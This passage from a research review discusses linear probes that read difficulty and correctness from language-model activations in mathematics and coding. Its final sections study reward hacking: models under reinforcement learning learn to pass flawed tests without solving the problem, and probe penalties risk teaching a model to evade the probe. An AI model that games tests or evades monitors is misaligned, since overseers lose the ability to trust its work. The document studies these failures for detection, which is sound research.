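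A probe that detects only difficulty has a limited AUC, because a model can make a mistake on an easy problem and get a hard one right. Suppose half the problems take two steps and half take six, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. It solves 81% of the short problems and 53% of the long ones. Short problems then make up 60% of its successes and 29% of its failures. A probe that detects the number of steps perfectly has an AUC of

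0.60 × 0.71 + ½(0.60 × 0.29 + 0.40 × 0.71) ≈ 0.66,

where the second term counts ties as half. To do better, it would have to detect the mistakes themselves.

### Errors in a single sum

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, detected individual mistakes. They gave the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and read its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. One set of probes predicted the first digit the model would write, and another predicted the correct first digit. Both sets were over 90% accurate in late layers, and the second could often decode the correct digit even when the model was about to write a different one.

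A regression that predicted the digit as a single number failed because the activations for the ten digits lie roughly on a circle, and projecting a circle onto a line can't keep the digits in order from 0 to 9. A logistic regression with separate weights for each digit worked well, as did a probe that projected the activation onto a plane and converted its angle into a digit.

The model must have done at least part of the addition itself. The probes could have added the two numbers, since the activations also contain them, but the digits of those numbers were already easy to decode at layer 5, while the correct result became decodable only much later. Sun and colleagues detected errors with over 90% accuracy, either by comparing the two predicted digits or by training a classifier directly on whether the answer was right.

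Without retraining, these detectors were up to 85% accurate on GSM8K problems that need only addition, about as accurate as detectors trained on the GSM8K steps. When reminded that a flagged step looked suspicious, the model corrected up to 11.8% of the errors the detector had caught.

This doesn't contradict the poor transfer that Chrabąszcz and colleagues found between GSM8K and MATH. Sun and colleagues predicted whether the next digit would be right, and read the activations when the model had nearly finished computing it. Their test problems used the same operation as the training sums, and they had the model write every step as an equation, so the probe always read the same symbol at the same stage. Chrabąszcz and colleagues predicted whether the final answer would be right from free-form reasoning, on problems that call for different methods. An arithmetic probe would miss a GSM8K answer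 that is wrong because the model misread the question, even though every sum is right.

Both results come from post-trained models. Repeating the addition experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B would be straightforward, because a base model can continue "327+471=" without chat markers. If its errors were just as easy to detect, pretraining would be enough to explain the result.

### Difficulty before and after post-training

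Lugoloobi and Russell probed 60 models for the difficulty of problems rather than the model's own success. They used mathematics problems from the American AMC school competitions and coding problems from the contest site Codeforces, both with difficulty ratings based on how people performed. They also used GSM8K, with ratings based on how often language models solve each problem.

The AMC ratings come from item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each problem together. In its simplest form, the probability that a student with ability a solves a problem with difficulty b is

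P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

A student with ability 1 would solve a problem of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and one of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. The researchers trained linear regressions on 500 problems from each collection and measured the rank correlation between true and predicted difficulty.

They list the results for each model but mostly discuss model size and specialised training. Comparing each base model with its post-trained version shows a large difference between mathematics and coding.

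| Model | AMC: base → post-trained | Codeforces: base → post-trained | GSM8K: base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.842 → 0.860 | 0.587 → 0.734 | 0.469 → 0.533 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.860 → 0.864 | 0.624 → 0.757 | 0.489 → 0.549 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.868 → 0.874 | 0.649 → 0.811 | 0.526 → 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.838 → 0.847 | 0.561 → 0.629 | 0.506 → 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.841 → 0.849 | 0.630 → 0.616 | 0.530 → 0.504 |
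| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.855 → 0.850 | 0.592 → 0.720 | 0.499 → 0.499 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.834 → 0.852 | 0.543 → 0.720 | 0.401 → 0.465 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.857 → 0.857 | 0.578 → 0.692 | 0.516 → 0.513 |

Across these eight pairs, the correlation rose by an average of 0.11 on Codeforces and less than 0.01 on AMC. This is the most direct evidence that post-training can improve a probe far more in coding than in mathematics, at least for predicting difficulty for humans. Distillation had a similar effect. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B had correlations of 0.871 on AMC and 0.718 on Codeforces.

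The amount of training data is an unlikely explanation, since the published post-training mixes contain at least as much mathematics as code in most stages. The AMC scores may have had less room to improve. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted human difficulty on AMC problems from word frequencies alone, with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74. Much of what makes these problems hard for people is therefore visible in their wording, and a base model can represent that without post-training.

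The choice of which token to probe may also contribute to the gap in coding. Lugoloobi and Russell put every problem in a chat format, even for base models, and probe the tokens that follow the problem. Half of the best probes for Codeforces were at the last token, while the best positions for mathematics were more spread out. If coding difficulty is easiest to read at the final chat marker, base models are at a greater disadvantage in coding because they have seen few such markers. Probing base and post-trained models at the last word of the problem would test this.

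These results don't fully explain the pattern Gilg found in Gemma 3 27B, where the gap in task preferences was large in both mathematics and coding. A better representation of difficulty could contribute to the gap in coding. But the difficulty probes hardly improved in mathematics, so the gap there probably has another cause, unless Gemma differs from the Llama and Qwen models in the table.

More specialised training had mixed effects. Compared with the ordinary instruct versions of Qwen2.5, several 7-billion-parameter models with extra training on code or reasoning had Codeforces scores 0.03 to 0.04 higher, while three 32-billion-parameter models with extra training on code scored 0.05 to 0.06 lower. Differences of this size are hard to interpret with only 500 problems.

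### Difficulty during reinforcement learning

To see how difficulty probes change during training, Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a version of GRPO on 8,890 mathematics problems. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 64.7% to 76.2%. They saved the model at every step and fitted new probes each time, so their results don't show whether a probe fitted at one step still works at later steps.

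Probes for human difficulty on AMC stayed stable or improved. Probes for the model-based ratings on GSM8K got worse in most early and middle layers, by as much as half. Once the researchers removed the overall training trend from probe performance and MATH-500 scores, checkpoints with better AMC probes scored higher on MATH-500, while those with better GSM8K probes scored slightly lower. They conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens a stable signal of human difficulty and overwrites a noisier model-based one.

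Besides having ratings from a different source, AMC problems are much closer to the training data than school word problems are, which could also explain why their probes held up better. Rating the same problems using both sources would separate these explanations. The correlations with test performance also come from one training run, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so there are far fewer independent observations than the number of steps suggests.

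A fall of up to half also seems surprising because activations changed little in the models Tsatsos examined that were trained only by reinforcement learning. Lugoloobi and Russell used a learning rate ten times that of the recipe they followed, which may have changed activations more. Their main results cover only mathematics, and they did not track the Codeforces probes during training.

Difficulty for people also differs from difficulty for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two on the same AMC problems, using two Qwen mathematics models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Linear probes predicted human difficulty with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' success rates with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64.

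As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort increased, its own success became harder to predict, with the correlation falling from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. The correlation for human difficulty barely changed. All three settings use the same weights, so training can't be the cause of the drop. With more reasoning, the outcome may depend more on what happens after the probe has read the activations. Post-training that teaches a model to reason at length could therefore lower a correctness probe's score without damaging any representation.

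Difficulty probes seem to transfer at least roughly between mathematics datasets. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a linear probe on olympiad problems and found that it rated the school problems in GSM8K as easier. This is a much weaker test than predicting which of two school problems a model will get wrong.

### Predicting whether code will work

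Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, probed Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 at the end of each of 444 programming task prompts, before the model wrote any code. The probe predicted whether the program would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881. Longer tasks tend to be harder, and task length alone predicted passing with an AUC of 0.657. When Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every coordinate of the activations, the probe still had an AUC of 0.842.

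Length is a weak baseline, though. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran a similar test on tasks from the same source, LiveCodeBench, predicting whether at least one of five programs would work. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, the probe reached 0.91 and word frequencies alone reached 0.86. The activations may therefore add only a little information about a task's difficulty beyond its wording. The probe's lead over the baseline in Di Cicco's result might also be smaller if the baseline used the words of the task.

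Probes can also read the activations after the model has processed a finished program. A correct program can then be paired with an incorrect one for the same task, so the task's difficulty gives no clue to which is correct. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes earlier work in which a direction built from such pairs ranked programs better than the model's output probability or its stated confidence. The two programs may still differ in length or style, so the paper also builds directions from programs with small deliberate changes.

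Errors may be easier to detect than correctness. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) mentions an experiment by Tahimic and Cheng that found directions that predicted errors in code but none that predicted correctness. An error can leave a specific trace, such as a wrong variable, but a correct program only has to lack errors.

There is less evidence on coding than on mathematics, especially about the effects of post-training. The comparison of base and instruct models on Codeforces is about difficulty, and neither Di Cicco nor Lugoloobi and colleagues use their probes to compare correctness before and after training. No experiment like that of Ashuach and colleagues shows whether a model's activations contain private information about its coding errors. Coding could resemble mathematics, because the difficulty lies in the problem, or it could resemble factual questions,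 because success also depends on remembering how a particular library works.

### Reward hacking

If the tests used as the reward in reinforcement learning are incomplete, a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. A correctness probe then needs to distinguish whether a program is correct from whether it will pass the tests, although the two normally coincide.

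In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked these properties through reinforcement learning with deliberately flawed tests, mainly in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. At each checkpoint, they asked the model to assess the same set of problems and candidate programs. Other models scored these assessments for three abilities: telling correct programs from incorrect ones, predicting what the tests would accept, and working out how a program could pass without solving the problem.

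The researchers then computed a difference-of-means direction for each ability from high-scoring and low-scoring assessments at step 200, using activations from just before the model began each assessment. They applied the same directions to every earlier checkpoint. The table shows how well the directions predicted high scores on held-out examples, and when each ability first appeared in the activations and in the assessments.

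| Ability | AUC | Rise in activations | Rise in assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling correct from incorrect programs | 0.86 | Step 22 | Step 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 0.90 | Step 43 | Step 47 |
| Working out how to pass without solving | 0.85 | Step 96 | Step 103 |

Sustained reward hacking began only around step 164. The assessments also predicted later hacking in checkpoints that were still mostly honest, so they could give developers an early warning.

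The rise in the activations is weaker evidence that new representations formed. The directions come from a late checkpoint, and the researchers tracked the average activation along them. If training gradually shifted all the activations towards their values at step 200, the averages would rise even if the model had not learned to distinguish good programs from bad ones. Such a shift caused the false alarms that Shire and Kim found in harmfulness probes, but it would be less likely to produce the same order in the activations as in the written assessments. Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint would show whether the two groups of programs had moved apart.

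There is better evidence that the directions affect behaviour. Removing all three cut the rate of reward hacking by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. However, the intervention also increased ordinary failures on the flawed tests, so Beigi and colleagues don't present it as a way to prevent hacking without side effects.

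In another experiment, complete tests replaced the flawed ones after hacking had become common. The rate of hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's assessments still showed all three abilities about as often as before. When the flawed tests returned, sustained hacking reappeared after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. As with refusal, training had changed the behaviour without removing the ability behind it.

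A probe for reward hacking may need refitting as training proceeds. In *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a probe trained before reinforcement learning became less reliable at some later checkpoints, but a new linear probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint. The information was still present, as in the updated models that Duan tested. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, by contrast, new probes recovered only about half of the loss.

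Developers can also use a probe's score as a penalty during training, though this could teach the model to evade the probe instead of behaving honestly. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and report that the share of passing programs that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, while their detector remained accurate. Their prompts encouraged shortcuts, because the model took them in only 0.9% of attempts under a neutral prompt.
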